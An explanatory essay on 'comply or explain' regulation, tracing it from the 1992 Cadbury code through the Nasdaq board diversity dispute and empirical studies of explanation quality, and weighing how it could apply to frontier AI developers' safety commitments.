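# Comply or Explain for Frontier AI Developers: Between Disclosure and Mandates

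## What does "comply or explain" mean?

"Comply or explain" is a type of rule under which a firm must either follow a stated standard or explain why it has not. The rule comes from British corporate governance, the field concerned with how boards run companies and answer to their shareholders. A committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code for British boards in 1992, and ICAEW, the English accountancy body, says it is widely regarded as the first to work this way. Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance in Brussels, wrote in *Comply or Explain* (2012) that every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the British code, published that collection of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary.

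Rule-makers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though each law sets its own threshold. A safety framework is a developer's own document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A code of practice is a text that a public body writes or commissions on what developers should do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Japan's 2026 code for generative AI both contain some duty to explain. Whether such a duty makes developers more accountable than a duty only to publish depends a good deal on how the rule is designed.

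### The five parts

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, sets out the current "comply or explain" rule in its rules for listed companies, and the FRC supplies the code and the guidance.

- The *benchmark* is the outside standard. In Britain it is the UK Corporate Governance Code, a descendant of the 1992 text.
- The *statement of compliance* goes in the annual report. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*, a company must state whether it complied with all relevant provisions throughout the year and, if it did not, which ones it departed from and, for continuing requirements, for how long.
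- The *explanation* gives the reasons. The listing rule asks for no more than "the company's reasons for non-compliance". The guidance in the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) goes further: a good explanation gives the background, the case for what the company does instead, the risks and how the company limits them, and the date by which it means to comply.
- The *audience* is whoever receives the explanation and can question it or act on it. Here that means shareholders, and the FRC leaves it to them to decide whether a reason is satisfactory.
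- The *consequence* is whatever the audience can do about a bad answer. Shareholders can press the board, vote against directors or sell.

A firm breaks the rule only if it departs from the code without properly explaining why. The same listing rule also applies this mechanism to benchmarks other than governance codes, including climate reporting and board diversity targets. One target is that women hold at least 40% of board seats. A company that misses a target must say which one and give its reasons.

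### How the Cadbury Committee arrived at it

Around 1990, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck collapsed suddenly, although their published accounts had looked healthy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, which holds Cadbury's papers, investors' loss of confidence led the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession to set up the Cadbury committee in May 1991. While the committee was working, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International failed, and it emerged that Robert Maxwell had taken £440m from his companies' pension funds. Many in business feared a heavy-handed response, perhaps legislation on how boards must work.

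The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) recommended a voluntary code "coupled with disclosure" instead of a statute. The committee argued that a statute would set a minimum standard and tempt boards to follow the letter of the law but not its spirit. A voluntary code with disclosure could aim at best practice, allow for some differences between companies, and let shareholders press the slower ones to improve. The committee presented this as a belief, and the evidence came later. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

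Even so, the draft of May 1992 met some hostility. The head of the Institute of Directors called the proposals "divisive". The committee toned down several of them, including a right for shareholders to question the chairs of the audit and pay committees directly at the annual meeting.

The final code has nineteen short provisions. The board should meet regularly and keep a formal list of decisions that only it can take. Most non-executive directors, who have no management job in the company, should be independent of management. Executives' service contracts should not run beyond three years without shareholders' approval, and a committee made up wholly or mainly of non-executives should recommend executives' pay. At least three non-executives should sit on an audit committee. Under two other provisions, companies should report on internal controls and on whether the business is a going concern,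 but no company could do so yet because nobody had written the necessary guidance. Companies could still adopt the code at once and explain the gap, whereas a statute would have had to wait for the guidance.

The committee recommended that every listed company registered in the UK state in its annual report, for financial years ending after 30 June 1993, whether it complied with the code, and "identify and give reasons for" any departure. The Stock Exchange made this statement a condition of listing, and the committee expected it to enforce the requirement like any other listing obligation, if necessary by publishing a formal censure. Companies had to make the statement but did not have to follow the code. As worded, the requirement allowed a board to reject all nineteen provisions and keep its listing, provided that it gave a reason for rejecting each one.

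The committee wanted auditors to review the statement before publication, but only for the eleven of the nineteen provisions where they could verify compliance objectively. It did not want anyone to audit the reasons given for non-compliance.

A monitoring exercise of November 1994, which Cambridge Judge Business School lists among Cadbury's papers, found the statements in the annual reports of all but one of 631 companies. This figure does not measure the statements' quality, which later researchers have examined extensively. The term "comply or explain" came later, and Nordberg (2020) points out in *The Cadbury Code and Recurrent Crisis* that the 1992 code never used it.

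### One company under three rules

A hypothetical company listed in London has a founder who is both chair and chief executive. As chair, she leads the board that supervises her as chief executive. The Cadbury Committee called combining the two roles "a considerable concentration of power".

Under plain disclosure, the law requires a company to publish certain facts, such as the name and post of each director. If one person is both chair and chief executive, the company complies by listing both posts in its annual report. An informed reader notices the double role and may worry about it, but a less informed reader cannot tell that it is unusual. Neither learns why the board allows it.

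Under comply or explain, what a company must explain depends on the code's wording. The 1992 code called for a clear division of responsibilities at the top and, where one person held both posts, a strong independent element on the board with a recognised senior member. With such a board, our company could have reported full compliance in 1993 without explaining anything. The present code is stricter. Under Provision 9, as reproduced in Euronext (2024), the same individual should not exercise both roles. The company must now name Provision 9, say how long it has departed from it and give its reasons.

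A company might meet the FRC's standard for a good explanation by stating that its previous chief executive left in March and that the founder stepped in because a large contract was at a delicate stage. It would add that, until a successor arrives, the senior independent director leads the board whenever it discusses the founder's performance or pay, and that it expects to fill the post by next year's annual meeting. A shareholder then learns that the arrangement departs from accepted practice, why the board chose it, what the board has put in place meanwhile, and when to expect a change, and can check each point the following year. A bad explanation, such as "the board considers the present structure to be in the company's best interests", reveals little beyond the departure itself. The listing rule requires the auditors to review the statement on only a few provisions, and Provision 9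 is not one of them.

A mandate would forbid the founder from holding both roles, so the company would have to appoint someone else as chair. Readers would know of this requirement from the statute alone, but they would not learn whether the new chair is any check on the founder. If the company broke the law, its reasons might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the breach.

A mandate can also require a company to explain a breach without excusing it. Under a different part of the same listing rules, a company that no longer meets one particular requirement must describe the background and its reasons in the annual report, but the FCA says it may still act on the breach. A rule that requires an explanation is "comply or explain" only if a company that gives a good one is not in breach.

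Boards largely gave up the double role. Sarah Hogg, then chairman of the FRC, wrote in its anniversary essays that the double role was still common in 1992 but highly unusual twenty years later, and she credited the code. But the FRC maintains the code, and the trend may have had other causes. Cheffins (2015), in *The Rise of Corporate Governance in the U.K.*, argues that corporate governance would probably have become prominent in Britain in the early 1990s even without Cadbury.

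### Apply or explain, apply and explain, if not, why not

Several phrases close to "comply or explain" are in circulation, and one small word can change the duty.

Like "comply or explain", "apply or explain" lets companies either follow the standard or give reasons for not doing so. Becht writes that the Dutch code of 2003 and South Africa's third King code of 2009 adopted the phrase so that companies could depart from the benchmark "without shame". The new phrase changed the tone, putting less weight on best practice and more on disclosure, and Becht calls the effectiveness of this change debatable.

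"Apply and explain" requires a firm to follow the standard, which is normally a broad principle, and describe how it does so. Britain now combines the two approaches in a code that contains both Principles and more specific Provisions. A listed company must apply the Principles and report how it has done so, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate, but it may either comply with the Provisions or explain why it has not. The FCA calls these the "applying the Principles" rule and the "comply or explain" rule. Since January 2025, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*, a new Principle C has called for a clear explanation wherever a board reports a departure. Companies may still depart from a Provision, but explaining the departure clearly is now part of a Principle they must apply.

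Under comply or explain, a company that does not follow a recommendation must say so and give its reasons. Australia calls this "if not, why not," which makes the order of events clearer.

Becht would drop "comply" and have every company explain its governance under a common disclosure standard, with no benchmark to meet. He observes that a company that complies fully can say so in one sentence, as can one that does not comply at all, while a company with unusual arrangements may need more than a hundred pages. Embarrassment also drives companies to conform, whether or not the standard suits them. His proposal is a demanding form of plain disclosure, and it is a serious rival to comply or explain because it would draw explanations even from companies that now report full compliance.

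### Which of these amounts to accountability?

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum (the audience, in the terms used above). The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour, and one can check whether a given arrangement meets it. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his actor can be any organisation.

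For him, transparency alone does not qualify, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. He also requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum.

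The table sets his elements against what each type of rule supplies by itself.

| Element | Plain disclosure | Comply or explain | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum | None in particular | Shareholders, in the British version | Regulator or court |
| Duty to explain and justify | Facts only | Yes, for departures | Usually only after an alleged breach |
| Power to question | No | No | Yes, in an investigation or trial |
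| Judgement | By each reader's own standard | Against the benchmark | Against the law |
| Consequences | Only for failing to publish | Only for failing to state or explain | Penalties for the conduct itself |

Comply or explain goes beyond plain disclosure by setting a common standard and requiring companies to give reasons for departing from it, but it does not give anyone the power to question or punish them. British shareholders already have those powers under company law, because they elect the directors and can question them at the annual meeting. The Cadbury Committee relied on this, describing the compliance statement as a "ready-made agenda" for shareholders to take to boards. Without people who hold such powers, nobody would have the standing to challenge the explanations.

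A safety framework that an AI developer publishes voluntarily falls short at an earlier stage. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, but the developer wrote the benchmark and can amend it, after which there may be no departure left to explain. Under an outside code of practice, the developer no longer controls the benchmark, but the drafters still have to decide who receives the explanation and what that reader can do about a poor one.

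## How should a duty to explain work in theory?

Anyone who recommends comply or explain has to argue against both a mandate and plain disclosure. The argument against a mandate is that firms differ, so a single rule makes some of them spend money for no benefit. The argument against plain disclosure is that readers learn more, and firms take more care, when firms have to justify departing from a common benchmark.

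### The argument for flexibility

A regulator may well have found the practices that work best on average, but *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* (Luo and Salterio, 2014) points out that such practices need not be best for every firm. An unusual firm may reach the same goal more cheaply in another way, and a mandate would still make it pay for the standard practice.

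Luo and Salterio studied Canada, whose governance code contains 47 recommended practices. Fewer than 7% of the companies in their sample followed all 47, while about 45% followed between 42 and 46. Having an independent chair was the practice that companies most often left out and most often explained. Luo and Salterio attribute this to a shortage of qualified directors, because a company that insisted on fully independent committees would have to compete for scarce people or settle for weaker ones. They reason that so many companies would have been unlikely to skip the last few practices and risk bad publicity unless following them would have harmed them more than the publicity did.

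A sceptic could read the same figures as evidence that managers avoided the provisions that would constrain them most. Luo and Salterio tested the flexibility argument by giving a company two points for explaining an alternative that achieved the same aim, one for complying and none for silence or unexplained non-compliance. Companies with higher scores had higher market values, and the link weakened or disappeared under scoring methods that treated compliance as superior. This fits the flexibility argument, though well-run companies may simply write better explanations.

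Flexibility matters more when nobody yet knows what the best practice is. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but adapt less well to change and encourage box-ticking. Since many frontier AI safety practices are still immature and developers are best placed to improve them, they recommend starting mainly with mandatory principles under close oversight and probably adding more specific rules over time.

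Comply or explain offers another way to combine the two. A code can recommend a particular safety test, and a developer with a better test can use it instead and explain why. If several developers give the same good reason for departing from the code, the drafters also learn which provision to rewrite. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason not to take their explanations on trust.

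### The argument for justification

Suppose a developer's safety report does not mention outside testing. Under plain disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether the developer did none, did some and left it out, or never considered it. If the developer must report against a benchmark that has a provision on outside testing, it has to claim compliance or admit a departure, and any reader can spot the breach if it does neither.

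A benchmark also makes firms comparable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to disclose whether and how they considered diversity when choosing board candidates, but its rule did not define diversity. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2021) reports that when the stock exchange Nasdaq tried to compare its listed companies, it found that they used inconsistent definitions, often said nothing about race and buried their statistics in graphics. They could all have been obeying the law. If firms report against a common list of provisions, a reader can compare twenty of them, and an excuse that seems reasonable on its own may seem weak if the other nineteen complied.

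The duty may also affect a firm's decisions before it publishes anything. Someone at the firm has to write down the reason for a departure, and the firm may drop a departure that nobody can justify in writing. But a firm can also decide first and write the justification afterwards.

These benefits come with a loss of flexibility. As Becht warned, embarrassment can push a firm to conform even when it has a good reason to depart. Harper Ho (2017) lists flexibility and cost efficiency among the reasons for using comply or explain in US disclosure of environmental, social and governance matters, but a firm gets neither if it is afraid to explain.

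### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that a code of practice recommends a month of outside testing before a developer releases a new AI model. Following this provision costs the developer *c*. Departing from it costs *e*, the price of preparing and publishing an explanation, and may also bring a penalty *s*, such as a fine, lost customers or a fall in the share price. The audience does not always react, so *q* is the chance that it penalises the departure. On average, then, a departure costs *e* + *qs*, and the developer departs if

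*c* > *e* + *qs*

If the audience recognises a departure as justified, it imposes no penalty, and the departure costs only *e*.

If *e* = $1 million, *q* = 0.3 and *s* = $20 million, an unjustified departure costs $1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million.

Firm A would lose 10 by complying, because the month's delay would lose it a contract. It has an equally safe alternative, which is to release the model to a few vetted customers first and have outsiders test it during that stage. The audience accepts the explanation, so A departs and loses 1. Firm B would lose only 4 by complying. It has no alternative and merely wants to launch sooner, and skipping the test would harm other people. B complies, because 4 is less than the 7 it would lose by departing.

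If the audience is less attentive and *q* falls to 0.1, an unjustified departure costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, so B departs as well. Both firms then behave as they would under plain disclosure, except that they also write explanations that hardly anyone acts on.

If *q* returns to 0.3, the penalty doubles to 40, and the audience cannot tell A's good reason from B's bad one, any departure costs 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13. That is more than the 10 A would lose by complying, so both firms comply, as they would under a mandate.

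The total costs can be compared once the harm from B's departure has a value, say 15. The totals below exclude the penalties.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Cost of complying and explaining | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | Departs | Departs | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Comply or explain, *q* = 0.3, *s* = 20 | Departs | Complies | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Comply or explain, *q* = 0.1, *s* = 20 | Departs | Departs | 2 | 15 | 17 |
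| Comply or explain, *q* = 0.3, *s* = 40, audience cannot tell A from B | Complies | Complies | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Mandate | Complies | Complies | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The saving over a mandate comes entirely from firm A, which spends 1 on explaining instead of 10 on complying. Comply or explain with an inattentive audience has the worst total, because the firms pay for explanations and the harm still happens.

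### When the rule really lies between the two

For a firm with a good reason not to comply, explaining has to be less burdensome than complying. If A could justify its decision only by publishing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, *e* might rise above 10, and A would comply just to avoid explaining.

Departing must cost a firm more than complying if its reason is bad. In B's case, *qs* must be at least 3. Because the chance of a penalty is multiplied by its size, a rule-maker can offset an inattentive audience with a heavier penalty. With *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 40, an unjustified departure costs 5 and B complies again. British experience suggests that *q* may be low. An article in Board Agenda, a publication for company directors, expresses doubt that institutional investors will police explanations and cites research finding that shareholders are apathetic even when explanations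 are inadequate.

Heavier penalties are safe only if the audience can judge reasons. With *s* = 40, A will still depart if the audience recognises its good reason more than a quarter of the time, because its expected cost then falls below 10. Under the original numbers, B will depart if it can pass off its bad reason as a good one more than half the time, because its expected cost then falls below 4. A stock sentence that any firm could copy makes this easier for B without helping A.

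If the audience cannot judge reasons at all, the size of *c* alone determines which firms depart. The original numbers still give the right result, but only because the harmless firm happens to have the higher cost of complying. If the costs are swapped, so that complying costs the harmful firm 10 and the harmless firm 4, and a departure costs 7, the harmful firm departs and the harmless one complies. No single penalty can then produce the right result, because any penalty large enough to stop the harmful firm from departing also stops the harmless one.

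The model also assumes that firms report their departures honestly. Suppose B can falsely claim compliance at an expected cost of 2, allowing for the chance of exposure. Lying then costs B less than complying (4) or admitting the departure (7). A heavier penalty for admitted departures makes lying more attractive, so somebody has to check the claims of compliance as well as read the explanations.

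Finally, the benchmark has to be worth following. If outside testing did not reduce harm, B's compliance would waste 4, and a more attentive audience would only increase the waste.

### The dispute over Nasdaq's diversity rule

Nasdaq's board diversity rules raised the legal question in the United States of whether companies allowed to depart from a rule are free to do so in practice. In December 2020, Nasdaq asked the SEC to approve two linked rules. The first was a pure disclosure rule, under which each company would publish a yearly table of its directors' self-reported gender, race and LGBTQ+ status. The second was comply or explain. It would require most companies to have at least two "diverse" directors, one a woman and the other from an underrepresented minority or LGBTQ+, or explain why they did not. Smaller and foreign companies would have easier targets.

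The duty to explain was light. A company had to identify the requirement that applied to it and give its reasons for not meeting it. Nasdaq would not accept a bare statement of noncompliance, but it would check only that the company had given reasons, not whether they were good. A company that neither met the target nor explained why would have at least 180 days to fix this before Nasdaq moved to delist it.

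The SEC approved both rules in August 2021, reasoning that explanations would help investors decide how to invest and vote. It accepted that the rule might encourage some companies to appoint more diverse boards, and that some might fear explaining would hurt their reputation. But companies could choose how much to say, and those that objected could list on another exchange. Nasdaq told its critics that the rule was a disclosure framework and set no quota. In the model's terms, Nasdaq and the SEC were describing a small *e* and a tolerable *qs*.

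Peirce (2021), one of two SEC commissioners who voted against the rule, disagreed in *Statement on the Commission's Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes*. She argued that a company that admitted missing the target could expect bad publicity and perhaps shareholder lawsuits, customer boycotts and higher borrowing costs. No company would therefore consider explaining a realistic option, so "there is no real choice here". She also pointed out that Nasdaq had given companies time to phase the target in, as it did for its compulsory rules on boards. And she expected some companies to falsify their tables to avoid admitting they had missed the target. Her argument describes the case where *s* is high and the audience does not distinguish between reasons.

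An anonymous commenter argued that if Nasdaq wanted only disclosure, it could drop the target and publish the statistics, or make every company explain the make-up of its board. The SEC replied that it was not unreasonable to ask only the companies that missed the target. That is a fair defence of comply or explain, but it implies that the duty is not neutral, because a rule-maker that demands reasons from only one group of firms shows that it expects that group to be in the wrong.

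Two groups challenged the approval in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A panel upheld it in October 2023, but the full court vacated it on 11 December 2024 by nine votes to eight, according to the law firm Cahill's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025). The majority opinion in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, by Oldham (2024), relies on the wording of the Securities Exchange Act, which bars an exchange from regulating matters unrelated to the Act's purposes. Oldham took these to be mainly preventing fraud, manipulation and speculation and removing barriers to competition. He held that disclosure was not a purpose in itself and that the SEC had not connected board diversity with any of the Act's purposes. He added that a question of such economic and political weight needed clear authority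 from Congress. The court did not rule on the constitutional objections.

Oldham rejected the claim that the rule only required disclosure and called it a "public-shaming penalty". He inferred this from Nasdaq's references to objectives and from the duty to explain a failure to meet them, without evidence of what had happened to companies that explained. So the ruling does not settle whether *qs* was high.

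His other point is harder to answer. He wrote that even if diversity improved governance, that would justify only the table. To justify the explanations, Nasdaq would have to show that boards with "good" reasons for lacking diversity were better governed than boards with no reasons, and it had offered no grounds for believing this. In terms of the model, he was asking for evidence that firms A and B differ. If they don't, the explanations can't help the audience sort them.

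Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting from Oldham's opinion, answered that investors wanted the information and that it was not the SEC's place to question whether they should. Large investors could already get it directly from companies, while small ones had to rely on incomplete public statements. He stressed that nobody would assess an explanation's substance, so a company could comply by saying that it did not consider the information useful to investors. This supports his view that the rule was not a quota, but it weakens the case for requiring explanations at all, because readers learn too little from such a statement to judge whether the company's reason is good.

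Nasdaq told its listed companies the next day that it did not intend to seek further review, as the law firm BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024) reported. The judgment leaves comply or explain available to American rule-makers. Oldham accepted that an exchange may go further and require most of a board's directors to be independent, because independent directors plausibly help prevent fraud. But an exchange needs legal authority over the subject of a benchmark, even if every company may depart from the benchmark.

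## How good are the explanations companies give?

European researchers have read thousands of companies' explanations, and their findings help in weighing Oldham's doubt about whether good reasons go with good governance. The researchers measure the compliance rate, which is the share of companies that report following every provision, separately from explanation quality, which is how well the others justify their departures. A high compliance rate can hide poor explanations. If 90 companies in 100 comply and the other ten write nothing useful, the compliance rate is still 90%, even though the "explain" half of the rule has failed.

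### How many companies comply

*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compares annual reports from 2004/5 and 2011/12 for the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies listed in London. It covers about 270 companies in each period, leaving out investment trusts and a few others. The share claiming full compliance rose from 25% to 53%. The rest departed from two provisions on average, down from 2.6. They departed most often from the provision on how many directors should be independent, followed by those on who sits on the audit and pay committees. Shrives and Brennan suggest that boards want to keep directors whose expertise they value, even if those directors no longer count as independent. This resembles the shortage of qualified directors that Luo and Salterio found in Canada.

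Larger companies report full compliance more often. In *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (2009), a working paper that preceded their 2013 journal article, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts examined the statements that 129 British and 128 German companies published in 2006. In Britain, 67% of the 30 largest companies reported full compliance, against 35% of the 50 smallest. In Germany, 40% of the 30 largest did, against 2% of the smallest group. Overall, 52% of the British companies and 14% of the German ones reported full compliance. But the German code had 82 provisions to Britain's 48 and was only four years old, and the German sample included much smaller companies.

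The newest British figures come from the FRC's yearly review of a sample of annual reports. *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) reports that 73 companies disclosed at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports 39 companies out of 100. These companies departed most often from the provisions on the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and the yearly review of the board's performance.

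Part of the earlier fall may be due to the provision that asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of the wider workforce. Many companies used to explain a departure from it, but only three did so in 2025. The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret because that was the first review against the 2024 code. Chance may also have contributed, since a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FRC considers 39% broadly consistent with a long-term pattern of about one third. The counts for 2022 and 2023 do not fit that pattern.

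None of these numbers is good or bad in itself. The FRC says that clear and convincing explanations matter more than the number of departures. A fall in departures could mean that governance has improved, that companies no longer dare to depart from the code and explain why, or that more of them claim compliance they have not achieved.

### How many departures come with a real reason

The usual method sorts explanations into three grades. A specific explanation gives reasons tied to the company's own circumstances, such as a named director's years of service. A general explanation could come from many companies. The lowest grade covers companies that give no explanation, or that identify their departure from the code without saying why.

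Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) graded 1,576 departures by FTSE 350 companies between 1998 and 2004 in this way. According to Shrives and Brennan's summary of the results, companies often used standard wording, and many gave no explanation at all. Shrives and Brennan applied similar grades to explanations from 2004/5 and 2011/12. The compliance rate doubled between those periods, while the share of explanations they rated as specific fell from 45% to 40% and the share they rated as general rose from 25% to 33%.

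The number of general or inadequate explanations still fell, from 244 to 124, because companies had fewer departures to explain. The share of explanations that were specific rose from 39% to 51% among the 100 largest companies but fell from 47% to 35% among the next 250.

Seidl and colleagues wanted finer distinctions and drew their categories from the texts themselves. Two of them separately sorted 50 passages, compared their results and agreed on a list of categories. They tested the list on another 100 passages, merged the categories that overlapped and then sorted the rest, 708 departures in all. The categories distinguish between companies that only disclose a departure, those that also describe what they do instead, and those that offer a justification. They divide justifications into objections to the provision, reasons specific to the company, and "empty" ones. The German photo company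 CeWe Color gave an empty justification when it said it departed from a provision to maintain its existing practice.

The table shows compliance rates alongside the share of departures for which companies gave no real reason. That share covers the lowest of three grades in Shrives and Brennan, and mere disclosure and empty justifications in Seidl and colleagues.

| Companies and period | Source | Full compliance | No real reason given |
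|---|---|---|---|
| UK, FTSE 350, 2004/5 | Shrives and Brennan | 25% | 30% |
| UK, 129 largest, 2006 | Seidl and colleagues | 52% | 24% |
| UK, FTSE 350, 2011/12 | Shrives and Brennan | 53% | 27% |
| Germany, 128 companies, 2006 | Seidl and colleagues | 14% | 47% |

In Britain, the share of departures without a real reason stayed near a quarter, although compliance rates differed widely. An older British study, Pass (2006), which Shrives and Brennan also summarise, had a similar result. It judged 70 explanations from 50 companies to be acceptable or unacceptable, and 11 of the companies failed.

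German companies gave no reasons for almost 40% of their departures from the corporate governance code, partly because their duty was weaker. German law required them only to declare departures, and the request for reasons appeared in the code. Some German lawyers had expected companies to give reasons anyway out of self-interest. But British companies also left out reasons for about 15% of departures, even though the British listing rule required them. Seidl and colleagues add that many of the smaller German companies had a dominant shareholder, often a family, so they had less need to persuade outside investors.

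Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, also found a high level of compliance but insufficient explanations. She applied a single method to 237 annual accounts from 2005 to 2007 across the five countries. Compliance and the quality of explanations were both related to a company's size and to how long its country had used comply or explain.

Hooghiemstra (2012) studied which companies give poor explanations, scoring those of Dutch companies from 2005 to 2009 (331 yearly observations). He gave one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for a specific one. According to Shrives and Brennan, he found less informative explanations at companies with weaker boards, more debt, more dispersed shareholders and fewer financial analysts following them. Explanations therefore tended to be worst where the board was a weak check and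 few outsiders had much reason to read them.

The FRC (2024) said that explanations could still be improved. The FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear and meaningful ones, but in 2026 it again called their quality inconsistent. The annual announcements count departures but do not give the share of explanations that were good, so they cannot show a trend in quality. Companies now seem to meet the basic requirement of identifying the provision they depart from. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that almost all the departing companies did this clearly.

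### What reasons companies give

British companies more often asked for time to comply than claimed to have a better alternative, which is the case the argument for flexibility concerns. More than half of the British departures that Seidl and colleagues studied were temporary or transitional, when the relevant categories are added together. For example, a director had left mid-term and the board no longer had enough independent members, or the company had only just joined the stock market. In 2025 the FRC also found that most departures from the provision on audit committees were temporary and often followed changes on the board.

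Reasons based on the special nature of a company's industry made up less than 2% of the total in each country, although some German writers had expected many of them. Seidl and colleagues conclude that the same rules can suit companies in different industries. But boards do much the same job across industries, so this finding may not apply to benchmarks on technical subjects.

Other companies objected to the provision itself. This was the most common explanation among the 30 largest companies in both countries, although in Britain it accounted for only five of 18 cases. Seidl and colleagues note that the rule was not designed for such objections, because these companies were saying that the provision should not apply to anyone. But the drafters eventually changed a provision that barred the chair from sitting on the pay committee, after British companies kept refusing to follow it.

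### Seven characteristics of a good explanation

Three grades cannot show what is wrong with a poor explanation. Shrives and Brennan therefore proposed seven characteristics for judging explanations. They drew these from earlier research and from the qualities that international accounting standards set out for financial information, such as being easy to understand, compare and verify.

- *Location* is where the explanation appears. They considered the start of the corporate governance report the best place, along with the end, and thought explanations scattered through the report hard to follow. The share of companies using the start rose from 54% to 63%.
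- *Comprehensiveness* is whether the company names the provision by its number and gives its own explanation alongside. Only 36% of companies gave both the number and a description of the departure in 2004/5, but 58% did in 2011/12.
- *Originality* is whether the company wrote the explanation itself. Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through Turnitin, a program that detects plagiarism. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came mostly from the code. Over a third also matched student essays, apparently because students had quoted them.
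- *Length* is the number of words. The average rose from 74 to 87. Shrives and Brennan preferred 100 to 199 words and considered anything under 30 too brief.
- *Complexity* combines the share of sentences in the passive voice with the Flesch score, a measure of readability based on the length of words and sentences. Standard English scores 60 or more. The explanations averaged 23 in both periods, which makes them very hard to read.
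- *Specificity* is how closely the reasons fit the company's own circumstances, using the three grades described above.
- *Attestation* is whether an auditor has commented on the company's compliance. No auditor raised a concern in either period.

Shrives and Brennan did not combine the seven characteristics into one score, and they are plainly not equally valuable. Specificity comes closest to what an audience needs, because readers can only judge a reason if it is specific. Where the company prints the reason matters less, since placement cannot make a vague reason specific.

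### A weak and a stronger explanation

The FRC gives two examples without naming any company. Both concern Provision 21, which recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years. The weak example, which the FRC paraphrased, comes from a company that used its own anonymous questionnaire and added only that "this approach was considered sufficient to promote honest and transparent feedback".

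In the stronger example, the company explains that an external review was due in 2021. The board had changed a lot over three years, and each year its nomination committee decided an external review would be of limited benefit. The company instead ran internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of an outside survey, and the board would choose a method for 2025 during that year.

| Characteristic | Weak example | Stronger example |
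|---|---|---|
| Location | Depends on where the company prints it | Depends on where the company prints it |
| Comprehensiveness | No provision number, and no mention that an external review was due | No provision number, but the missed review is clear |
| Originality | Any company could use it | Refers to the company's own recent history |
| Length | 24 words, too brief | About 120 words, in the preferred range |
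| Complexity | Both sentences passive | Three of four sentences passive |
| Specificity | General at best | Specific, with dates and a reason |
| Attestation | None | None |

In the weak example, the company describes what it did but does not explain why it did not bring in an outsider. A shareholder could not tell whether the board was saving money, avoiding criticism or waiting for a new chair to settle in. With the stronger example, a shareholder can check how many directors changed and ask whether that was a good reason to go without an outside view. One could even argue that a board with so much turnover needed an outsider more than most.

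The stronger example also has gaps that the seven characteristics do not reveal. The FRC wants companies to give the date of their last external review and say whether they plan another, but this company does neither. If the review due in 2021 followed the usual three-year cycle, the last one took place in 2018. Although the explanation is specific, it commits the company only to making a decision, so the company could reuse the same text the following year with the dates changed.

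### Is a short explanation always a bad one?

Shrives and Brennan admit that length is an odd measure of quality. They defend it by arguing that companies have a motive to say as little as possible about a departure, and that a longer explanation usually takes more effort. In their trial run with 20 companies, no explanation under 30 words described the circumstances adequately. In 2011/12, about one explanation in eight was that short.

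But some good reasons are simple. Seidl and colleagues report that small German companies often departed from provisions on setting up specialist committees because their supervisory boards had only three members. Such a company might write, "Our supervisory board has three members, so separate committees would serve no purpose." This invented explanation is about as short as CeWe Color's, which gave readers no information. At 13 words, it falls in the lowest of Shrives and Brennan's length bands, yet it gives a reason that anyone can check and that most readers would accept.

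An explanation needs to give readers enough information to judge the departure. A company whose founder is both chair and chief executive has to describe its safeguards, because the risk is serious and readers cannot see the safeguards from outside. A very short explanation justifies a closer look, but a minimum word count would mostly add length without adding information. The FRC found in 2026 that the most effective reports were not necessarily the longest.

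### How far to trust the graders

In the table above, two teams using different categories found that companies gave no real reason for 24% to 30% of British departures, so an estimate of about a quarter is fairly safe. Whether most explanations were poor depends on the definition. The figure from Seidl and colleagues rises from 24% to about 41% if it includes companies that only describe what they do instead, and Shrives and Brennan's figure for 2011/12 rises from 27% to 60% if general explanations count as poor.

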